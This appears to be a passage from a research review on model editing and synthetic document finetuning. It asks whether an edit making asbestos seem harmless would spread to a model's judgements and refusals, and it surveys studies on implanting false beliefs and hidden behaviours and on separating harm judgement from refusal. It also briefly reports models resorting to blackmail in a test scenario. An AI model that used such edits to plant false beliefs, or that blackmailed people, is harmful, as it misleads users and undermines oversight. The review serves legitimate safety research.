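People usually get help from context that a one-sentence edit lacks, such as who is making the claim and on what evidence. In SDF, the universe context can supply it. But some edits are so drastic that even their author could not say what follows. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if the moon were made of cheese, and whether the Apollo astronauts then brought back cheese and called it rock. Claims this central to everything else are the hardest test of an editing method and also the ones with no answer key. (They are close kin to the egregious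 claims that SDF had trouble implanting.)

When researchers edit a fact, they can use rules to decide which neighbouring facts should change. Huang and colleagues, who measured the loss of neighbouring facts in GPT-J, sort the neighbours before making each edit. If the American president changes from Biden to Trump, a logical rule gives the new First Lady, and the country's capital, currency, language and continent go on a list of facts to preserve. No comparable rule sorts the neighbours of "asbestos is harmless", because whether each one should change depends on why asbestos is supposed to be harmless.

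### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world so that the correct answers would be indisputable. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and added dependencies between facts, for example making a person's likely occupation depend on where they were educated. From this they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering about 100,000 true facts, and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on them from scratch.

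They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences by counting. To predict someone's occupation, it averages over the places where that person might have studied:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

The researchers edited the Bayesian model by adding extra observations of the new sentence, a thousand in one version, and edited the language model with a rank-one LoRA update. They could then compare the two models' probabilities on anything connected with the edit. In one case, they changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. The Bayesian model's best guess at her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make the same change.

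That case was typical. The language model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt. When the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the language model agreed with the Bayesian model 1 per cent of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edit was almost entirely local. The new fact didn't extend to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. On average, the gap between the probabilities of the two forms grew from 0.40 to 0.52.

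The setting helps to explain this stark result. The corpus states people's occupations outright, so the language model could memorise them without learning that schooling affects occupation. The model had also failed to learn what words such as "not" and "or" mean, even before it was edited. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

They also give a more general reason to expect failure. Predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text never requires a model to revise a belief, so a few more steps of the same training are unlikely to trigger a skill the model never needed to learn. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, but it still applies to what their weights do without that reasoning.

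### Relations that carry their own reverses

Kim and colleagues give the clearest case of an edit to a model's weights spreading beyond the edited fact. They generated 1,000 families of ten people with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half the families, the training text contained all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out the father and mother facts, which a model could infer from the rest if it had learned how the relations fit together.

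One study trained 27 models of about 206 million parameters from scratch, varying the random seed and the weight decay, a penalty that discourages pure memorisation by keeping weights small. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, all of them failed on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some reached nearly perfect accuracy and others still failed, even at the same setting.

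The researchers then looked for a difference inside. In the successful model they examined most closely, the middle layers had a bilinear structure. This means that a table of numbers M_r for each relation r, combined with the model's states for two people s and o, gives a score for whether r holds between them:

score = sᵀ · M_r · o

Take a family of Ann, her husband Bob and their son Cal, and let every table have one row and one column per person. M_husband has a 1 where Ann's row meets Bob's column and 0 everywhere else. M_mother has a 1 where Cal's row meets Ann's column. Two more relations now come free:

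M_wife = M_husbandᵀ

M_father = M_mother · M_husband

Flipping the husband table along its diagonal puts the 1 in Bob's row and Ann's column, so Bob's wife is Ann. Multiplying the mother table by the husband table links Cal to his mother's husband and puts a 1 in Cal's row and Bob's column, so Cal's father is Bob. If we edit one fact and make Dan Ann's husband, the 1 in the husband table moves to Dan's column. Without any further edits, the same two formulas now give Ann as Dan's wife and Dan as Cal's father.

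In real models, the same relation tables fit all the families, so an edit to one marriage presumably changes the model's states for the people rather than the table. The reversed fact still follows, because Ann's score with Dan under "husband" and Dan's score with Ann under "wife" are the same number. The facts about the children follow only if the multiplication rule also holds for the altered states, which the algebra alone doesn't guarantee.

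Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 edits per model. Each edit changed who someone's husband was by finetuning part of a single layer on the new fact. Models with and without the structure learned that fact almost perfectly. In models with the structure, the edit generally spread to the reversed fact and the facts about the children, whereas in the other models it almost never spread to these facts and disturbed unrelated facts more. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest, perhaps because later layers could then build the structure from the corrected information.

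This is strong evidence that an edit's reach depends on the model as well as the editing method. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because nobody removed the structure from a successful model to see whether edits stopped spreading. The artificial families also follow fixed rules that determine what should follow from an edit. In these families, a mother's husband is always the father, so an edit that changes her husband is consistent only if it also changes her children's father. In real life, a woman's remarriage does not change who fathered her children.

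The asbestos example is even further from this setting. Deciding whether a renovator needs a respirator doesn't involve a chain of two relations, and few texts state the link in both directions hundreds of times. Edited models fail to apply a new definition in reverse, as we would expect if concepts lacked such a structure, but nobody has looked for that structure in concepts.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) claims that, in small models, an edit reaches two-step answers only if the model keeps facts in a memory it can address. It distinguishes two-step answers that become correct from those that merely change. In an ordinary dense network, up to a third of the two-step answers changed in some runs, mainly because the edit had disrupted a memorised answer. Making the memory coarser, so that facts had to share addresses, increased the share of unrelated answers that changed,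 from about 1.5 per cent to 5 per cent.

### When an edit bends its surroundings

Shared storage can do much more harm than that. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on text about 2,048 invented entities. The text placed them on three rings, each with the same entities in a different order, and described each entity's neighbours up to four places away in either direction. After training, the model's internal states for the entities also formed a ring, and the model could answer questions about unseen combinations of relations.

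The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour, between one and four places from the true one. They measured the damage to the ring by comparing the distances between all pairs of internal states before and after:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of distances, and the double bars denote the overall size of a table. The next table shows the average effect on a ring that the editing method was set up to protect. The last two columns give changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

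| Distance from the true answer | Distortion R | Recall of trained facts | Two-step inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | 20.8 | −67 | −71 |
| 3 | 25.3 | −75 | −79 |
| 4 | 27.3 | −75 | −79 |

Editing in one false fact about one entity destroyed most of what the model knew if the fact was off by two or more places, an effect Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Most of the increase in damage comes between one place and two, so the effect looks more like a threshold than a steady slope. Correcting facts the model had learned wrongly also lowered recall, by about 22 points. The researchers attribute the damage to the weights storing related and unrelated facts in overlapping form, so that a local change to the weights distorts the whole arrangement.

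This could explain why concept edits seem to do more collateral damage than fact edits, as Ma and colleagues found on Llama 2. A concept is connected to many instances, properties and parent categories, and giving "military person" the definition of a town moves it very far. But Nishi and colleagues varied only the distance. All their entities had the same number of neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing a well-connected item does more damage than editing an isolated one. Ma and colleagues also didn't measure how far each edit moved a concept. A fair test would swap many definitions of equal length and check whether swaps between distant categories do more harm.

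R is also limited as a measure of harm, because it rises whenever entities move relative to each other, even if two of them simply swap places and everything else stays the same. A successful concept edit should move some entities. If an edit really made a model treat asbestos as harmless, the model's state for asbestos should shift away from silica and towards cotton, and R would register that shift as distortion.

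### From small models to large ones

The results from the belief-revision test, the bilinear families and the rings all come from small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The case for expecting a result to hold for larger models is different for each kind.

Shattering has some direct support. Large models also arrange the months of the year in a ring, and Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. The ring survived fairly well when the false answers were one month off. When they were two and three months off, the ring became steadily more distorted and the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test fell. The decline was gradual, much milder than the collapse in the two-layer model, and it took all 36 contradictory edits to produce it.

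Factual updates also damage distant knowledge in larger models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) followed chains of connected facts from an update and found that correct answers became wrong up to five steps away. These long-range errors were more persistent in larger models, and the smallest instruction-tuned model was least affected. Because popular knowledge propagates more errors, editing a subject as widely documented as asbestos may do more damage than most edits.

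Kim and colleagues have not shown that the bilinear structure exists in any large pre-trained model, and they think it unlikely that such models store all knowledge in one form. The closest evidence concerns negation, and it is discouraging. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, start from the fact that a small change to the weights, Δθ, changes the model's score for a statement q by roughly

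Δs(q) ≈ g_q · Δθ

where g_q is the gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to raise that score fastest. For every update that makes "asbestos is harmless" more likely to make "asbestos is not harmless" correspondingly less likely, the two gradients would have to point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. In versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters and in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the similarity between facts and their negations was about +0.85. A typical small push towards a statement therefore also pushes towards its denial. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, which may account for much of this, and the measurement covered only the last part of each network.

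Chang and colleagues also proved that negation and reversal could in principle follow from any small update, provided the model separated the things in a statement from the relation between them. Combining facts is harder. A respirator is necessary if the dust is harmful and somebody will breathe it, so an edit has to act on an "and". They show that any rule for building the gradient of "p and q" from the gradients of p and q must be bilinear, like a product. A short calculation shows why that clashes with negation. Since "p and p" means the same as p, the rule B must give

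B(g_p, g_p) = g_p

Replacing p with its negation flips both signs on the left. The two minus signs cancel in the product, so the result is still g_p, when it should be −g_p. Only a zero gradient satisfies both requirements, and with a zero gradient no small update could change p.

Edits can still reach combined facts. Chang and colleagues set a deliberately strict standard, under which consequences must follow from every possible small update. Kim and colleagues' edits did reach facts that combined two relations, through particular updates in a nonlinear network. The proof rules out this happening automatically, so an editing method has to find a suitable direction for the update, make larger changes or rely on reasoning at answer time. SDF may be one way to find such a direction.

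### Grafting a belief from an earlier checkpoint

How far an edit spreads also depends on when in training it happens. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it on conversations and with rewards until it behaves as an assistant. Researchers usually apply SDF to the finished assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, instead trained on the synthetic documents from the base model and added the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the assistant:

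θ_graft = θ_assistant + Δ, with Δ learned on θ_base

They call this grafting. It imitates a model that met the documents before post-training, without the cost of repeating that post-training.

The table gives average results for five false claims on Qwen3-14B. The third row is ordinary SDF stopped early, when the belief was about as strong as in the graft. The reality gap is the difference between the model's probability that real things exist and its probability that made-up things exist. The last column measures how decisively the model prefers one item to another across many pairs. All scores are out of 100.

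| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| SDF on the assistant | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| SDF, stopped early | 84 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Graft | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

The reality gap matters because it is a sign of unwanted spread. SDF documents often mention invented companies and people, and a model that learns to treat these as real may start to treat other fictional things as real too. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. In a separate set of Qwen3-14B models, trained to have hidden behaviours such as promoting animal welfare, ordinary SDF raised the probability the models assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1 to 55 per cent, while grafting raised it to 25 per cent. The masked document tag that Slocum and colleagues used also removes most of the drift, but it weakens the trained behaviour.

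Grafting also transferred things other than false claims. Belief in the invented entities transferred almost completely, with scores of about 98 on both Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. Behaviour based on what the documents described transferred less reliably. On Llama, ordinary SDF raised the average score for the hidden behaviours from 27 to 75, while grafting raised it only to 43. Grafts from training on conversations that contained bad medical or financial advice made models broadly misaligned only when the added change was multiplied by 2.5 to 3.

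Values from documents about the principles an AI should follow did affect behaviour. Nutter and colleagues grafted these values onto a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and tested it in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. After the first stage of post-training, the grafted model blackmailed in 1.2 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for a control model and 31.5 per cent for a model trained on the documents before post-training. Post-training seems to have removed most of the documents' effect, but it did not affect the graft, which the researchers added afterwards. A graft can therefore overstate how far the values would spread if the same documents were included in ordinary training.

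Grafting's advantage over ordinary SDF depends on training the change before the model learns to follow instructions. In OLMo 3 32B, changes learned at any later stage damaged the model's preferences and its sense of what is real, wherever the researchers applied them. In the largest model they tried, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grafting still did less damage, but ordinary SDF did little. The reality gap fell from 84 to 77 with ordinary SDF and to 80 with a graft. That comparison rests on one trained behaviour and one run, with settings the researchers had not tuned for so large a model.

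None of these tests withheld specific consequences of a claim, so they measure where a belief spreads by mistake better than where it spreads by inference. The made-up and fictional things were also unrelated to the documents, so the results give little evidence about more closely related things, such as silica and asbestos.

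## When something harmful is edited to seem benign

An edit that makes asbestos seem harmless to a model should not change the model's view of silica, but it should change more than how the model describes asbestos. Suppose a shop asks the model to write an advertisement for loose asbestos fibre, sold as stage snow for school plays. An unedited chatbot should decline, because children would breathe the dust. The edit could change how the model describes asbestos, whether it judges the stage snow dangerous, and whether it declines.

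These don't have to change together. The table gives four possible results for a model that has learned to describe asbestos as harmless.

| Judgement of the stage snow | Response to the shop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous | declines | the edit changed only the description |
| dangerous | writes the advertisement | the edit disrupted the model's refusals but not its judgement |
| safe | declines | the word "asbestos" still triggers a refusal, or the model objects on legal grounds |
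| safe | writes the advertisement | the judgement followed the description |

The response alone is therefore poor evidence of the model's judgement. A model may write the advertisement despite detecting the danger, or decline without detecting it, so researchers have to measure judgement separately from refusal.

### Judging harm and refusing a request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two inside three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few special tokens that mark where it ends. The researchers compared the model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last of these markers. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored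 other requests by which average they were closer to:

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

Here h is the state for the new request, each μ is one of the averages, and cos measures how close two vectors are to pointing in the same direction. A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones.

The most useful requests for this test were the ones the models handled wrongly, either by accepting a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the end of these requests, the score mostly matched whether the request was harmful, but after the markers it mostly matched whether the model refused. So a model can refuse a request that scores as harmless in its internal state, and a refusal to discuss asbestos after an edit wouldn't prove that the old concept had survived.

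To find out whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues turned each pair of averages into a direction and added it to the state, an activation intervention. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. Because both directions caused refusals, the researchers could not tell from refusal counts whether the directions had different effects.

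The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion task". They gave the model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. "No" normally signals a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless.

| Change to the model's state | Ordinary reply to a harmless request | Answer to the question about harm |
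|---|---|---|
| None | helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction added | refuses more often | "Certainly" more often |
| Refusal direction added | refuses more often | mostly still "No" |

The harmfulness direction produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, as a changed judgement would. If it had only made the model more negative, it would have produced "No" in both. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

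When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction from harmless requests, the models tended to answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. The refusal direction probably acts partly on the choice between words like "yes" and "no", since it is hard to believe that making a model less inclined to refuse would make it see a request as more harmful. That would make the answer an imperfect measure of the model's judgement, but it doesn't explain why the harmfulness direction had opposite effects on the two kinds of reply.

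Zhao and colleagues also finetuned models to accept harmful requests. The models accepted more of them, but the harm score at the end of the request hardly changed. This resembles the model in the table that writes the advertisement while still judging the snow to be dangerous. However, the researchers report that the internal measure of refusal also hardly changed, even though the models refused less. An internal score can therefore stay the same while behaviour changes, so a stable harm score doesn't prove that the model still acts on its judgement of harm. The finetuning also taught the models how to respond without giving them new facts about the world, so its results don't predict the effect of training on thousands of synthetic documents that describe asbestos as safe.

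The harm score measures how harmful a whole request is, while a concept edit changes how the model represents an object mentioned in it. For example, "How do I dispose of old asbestos board safely?" is a harmless request about a dangerous material. If the edit changed the concept, the harm score should fall for the advertisement and barely change for the disposal question. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. An edit that changed one judgement of harm might therefore have fairly local effects, while an edit that acted on refusal would probably affect requests unrelated to asbestos.

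An edit can also change the facts in a model without changing its refusals. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found this when they implanted wrong instructions for dangerous tasks. But their edit never implied that the tasks were safe, so there was no reason to expect the refusals to change.

### Editing the judgement itself

Some researchers edit the judgement of an action and leave its description alone. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, adapted the subject-relation-object form of a fact edit to moral verdicts. One of their edits changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They used GPT-4 to generate more than 1,200 such edits, divided among four ethical theories, along with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring actions whose verdicts should not change.

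A weakness of the design for this question is that the new verdict often doesn't contradict the old one. Cheating can be both dishonest and creative. Another edit changes the effect of funding wildlife conservation from "protects biodiversity" to "protects tourism", and funding it is good either way. A model could accept every edit of this kind without judging anything harmful to be benign. Paraphrases also cannot show whether a model that calls cheating creative would recommend it to a student.

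In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used BehaviorBench, their benchmark of 1,001 moral scenarios, to edit either a model's verdict on an action or the action it chooses. A single edit of either type could shift the model's accuracy on moral questions about other scenarios. They saw no substantial difference between the two types, though they used different sets of scenarios for each.

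This looks like much better propagation than most concept edits achieve, but the change may have spread to answers it shouldn't affect. The researchers' definition of a successful edit requires every answer outside the edit's scope to stay the same, and a shift across unrelated scenarios violates that. Where accuracy falls, general damage to the model could also be the cause. If an asbestos edit also made a model rate lead paint and drunk driving as less dangerous, it would have changed how the model assesses danger in general, and might have taught it nothing specific about asbestos.

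An early edit from negative to positive concerned vaccines. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, worked with a small dialogue model of 90 million parameters that produced replies such as "i think they're bad. i don't trust them". Their system, SERAC, stored an instruction to be positive about vaccines in a separate memory. For each new question, a classifier g estimated the probability that the stored edit applied, and the system chose who would answer:

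answer = second model (edit, question) if g ≥ 0.5

answer = original model (question) if g < 0.5

The replies became warm. One called vaccines great and mentioned a childhood vaccination. Another was less coherent: "i think that they are a good thing. i don't agree with them". The original model was unchanged and still biased against vaccines, but it no longer received the questions that the classifier caught. It might still have answered a parent who asked how to prepare a baby for a clinic visit but didn't ask for an opinion.

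Mitchell and colleagues presented SERAC as a better way to control which questions an edit affects. Whether what the original model has learned changes doesn't matter for that purpose, but it does if the aim is to alter a concept. The edit also moved the model towards the usual view of vaccines, whereas an asbestos edit would move it away from the evidence.

### An opinion without its evidence

People who judge a thing to be safe can normally give reasons. If a model's judgement of asbestos had changed, the model should stop citing lung disease and give reasons that fit the new judgement. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with the opinions of public figures. The paper calls these "factual opinions" because they are a matter of record, such as whether a politician supports higher taxes on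 the wealthy.

They took 2,178 opinions held by 261 American public figures from OnTheIssues, a website that records politicians' positions, and reversed each one from support to opposition or vice versa. They used only opinions that the unedited models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could already recall. They tried eight methods: ROME, four kinds of finetuning and three ways of steering the models' internal state.

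The main measure is a consistency score from 0 to 2. A language model, GPT-4.1, gives 0 if the answer does not clearly state the new opinion. It gives 1 if the answer states the new opinion but offers no evidence, contradictory evidence or evidence without a proper source. It gives 2 if the answer also backs the opinion with consistent evidence, such as a speech or a vote. The researchers applied this score, or plain accuracy for multiple choice, to four aspects of an edit:

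- Efficacy: the question used in the edit, such as "What is Donald Trump's opinion on 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'?"
- Generalisation: paraphrases, yes-or-no questions in both directions, and multiple choice, with and without an instruction to analyse the evidence first.
- Persistence: a challenge stating that the person is well known to hold the original opinion.
- Locality: the same person's opinions on other issues, and other people's opinions on the same issue. Here the original opinion is the right answer, so a high score means that the edit left it alone.

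The table shows some results for Llama 3.1. CAA is a steering method. LoRA is the kind of finetuning that Slocum and colleagues used for SDF, though here the training text was just the new opinion. In the last row, the edit contained supporting evidence as well as the opinion.

| Method | Efficacy (0–2) | Multiple choice (%) | Multiple choice after analysis (%) | Persistence (0–2) | Same person, other issues (0–2) | Same issue, other people (0–2) |
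|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.04 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 52.2 | 14.1 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5 | 33.0 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 | 81.0 | 73.1 | 1.21 | 0.29 | 1.46 |

Steering mostly failed, perhaps because the researchers derived each vector from a single pair of prompts. ROME and most of the finetuning methods averaged about 1 for efficacy. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a superficial edit, in which the model states the new opinion but cannot support it. After one ROME edit, for instance, Llama stated only that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, while Mistral stated the same opinion and then described a bill she had backed to ban assault weapons.

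Those two answers get the same score, but they may have different causes. Mistral's answer is good evidence that the old knowledge remained, since the model went on to use it. Llama's could mean only that the model had learned to give a short answer, because the edit had taught it just a single sentence. Counting contradictory answers and short ones separately would be more informative than the average.

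The multiple-choice results show the gap between description and judgement more clearly. After ROME edits, Llama chose the new opinion 94.5 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once, but only 33 per cent of the time when it first had to analyse the evidence. After LoRA, the figure fell from 60.6 to 1 per cent. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, since the longer answer counted as correct only if the analysis also supported the new opinion. But the results still count against the idea that an edited model needs only time to reason. Ye and colleagues found that ROME-edited models often reasoned well from a new fact, but their questions required the model to use the fact. An instruction to analyse the evidence prompts the model to check the new opinion, and nearly all the evidence in its weights favours the old one. Asking an edited model to review the research on asbestos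 before advising on the stage snow would prompt the same check.

Challenges also weakened most edits. For ROME on Llama, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.91, but for another finetuning method it fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Challenges over several turns lowered the scores further.

Cao and colleagues then asked the edited models to include evidence supporting their answers, and ROME's efficacy score rose to about 1.9 on both models. The models invented this evidence. For example, one Llama answer cited a 2019 *Guardian* article in which Donald Trump supposedly defended abortion as a personal freedom. The models had therefore been able to defend the new opinion all along, but a language model can write support for almost anything when asked. Without a comparison with unedited models told to argue for the false opinion, the higher score doesn't show that the edit changed what the models treated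 as evidence.

Putting such evidence into the edit itself removed the need for the instruction. Accuracy after analysis rose to 73 per cent, and answers held up better when challenged. This resembles SDF on a very small scale, and it raises the same doubt that the model may be repeating evidence it was trained on.

ROME mostly damaged the model's knowledge of the edited person, whose other opinions scored 0.08 instead of 1.73. Including the evidence raised this only to 0.29. If the same happened with asbestos, the model would be more likely to lose the fact that asbestos resists fire than to start calling silica safe. Tests of general reasoning wouldn't reveal this damage, because the models edited with evidence did about as well as before on commonsense questions, school mathematics and fact-checking. Some of the apparent damage could be legitimate, though, because the locality score counts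 any change in the person's other opinions as an error. Someone who turned out to oppose higher taxes on the rich might well hold different views on public spending.

The benchmark is detailed, but it has no questions about the consequences of an edit. For example, a model that had absorbed Harris's new position on guns should predict a different vote on a firearms bill. The edited opinions are also other people's, so the model can learn that a politician favours something without judging it any differently itself.

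### From a false fact to a conclusion

The closest thing to a direct test comes from medicine, where a false fact about a drug can make a dangerous treatment look safe. In *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) made 1,038 false biomedical edits to GPT-J with a weight change of the same form as ROME's. One edit replaced the fact that insulin treats high blood sugar with the claim that it treats low blood sugar, which insulin would make worse.

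The edited model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one in 99.7 per cent of cases on the original prompt and 95 per cent on paraphrases. The researchers also had the model write freely about other aspects of each edited fact. In 79.8 per cent of cases, a program that compares the meanings of texts placed its text closer to the false statement. The researchers concluded that the model had built the false fact into its wider knowledge and could reason about it.

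The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. A text can resemble a false statement because it repeats the statement or just uses the same vocabulary. After an edit that made aspirin a cancer treatment, words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" became more common in the model's writing about it. Inference could explain this, but a mere association between "aspirin" and "cancer" would produce the same words. Nobody scored whether the model drew the right conclusions about, for example, which specialist should prescribe the drug or whether a patient should stop taking it before surgery.

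*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did score the conclusions that models drew from edited information. It combined existing sets of false, biased and unsafe statements to test how far the edits spread. After their weights were edited with ROME or MEMIT, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled most of the false facts. But they gave the answer that followed from those facts on only about a fifth of the questions that required several steps, a few percentage points more than before the edits. Supplying the facts in the prompt worked better, and methods that also split the question into steps brought the strongest models tested, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, to about 70 per cent.

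The scoring was generous, since a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its several wordings correctly. All the multi-step questions concern ordinary facts, such as who leads a country, while the biased and unsafe items have only single-step questions. The benchmark therefore shows that false facts often fail to reach later steps, but it doesn't test whether a false belief about danger reaches them.

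Mao and colleagues also found that models reasoned better from edits reflecting real changes in the world than from invented ones, and they suggest that plausible information is easier to absorb. If so, models would reason poorly from an edit that makes asbestos seem harmless. But most of the questions about real changes needed two reasoning steps, while most of those about invented facts needed three or more, which could account for much of the difference.

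### The experiment that is missing

Differently worded searches of the main preprint archive found no study that redefines a harmful object as benign and then scores a wide set of inferences left out of the edit, though one may exist elsewhere. The experiments on harm measure how models judge requests, the opinion study measures what models report about other people, and the medical study measures wording. SDF comes closest to the right method, but none of the claims that Slocum and colleagues are known to have tested presents a recognised hazard as safe.

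Such an experiment would need a better edit than "Asbestos is a harmless fibre", because a model could call asbestos harmless just by repeating that sentence. The edit should state only a physical property, for example that asbestos fibres dissolve completely in the lungs within an hour. The model would then have to infer that the dust is safe to breathe, that the stage snow is acceptable and that a renovator doesn't need a respirator. It might also have good reason not to draw these conclusions, because the edit doesn't explain why so many asbestos workers died.

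The experimenter could then score the description, the judgement and the response separately for each request. For the judgement, it would help to ask both whether the stage snow could cause harm and whether it is safe, so that a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question contradicts itself. Some requests should remain harmful for another reason, such as a request for help selling the fibre under a false name. A model whose concept had changed would decline to help with the false label but raise no health objection to the snow, while a model that had only become less likely to refuse might help with both.
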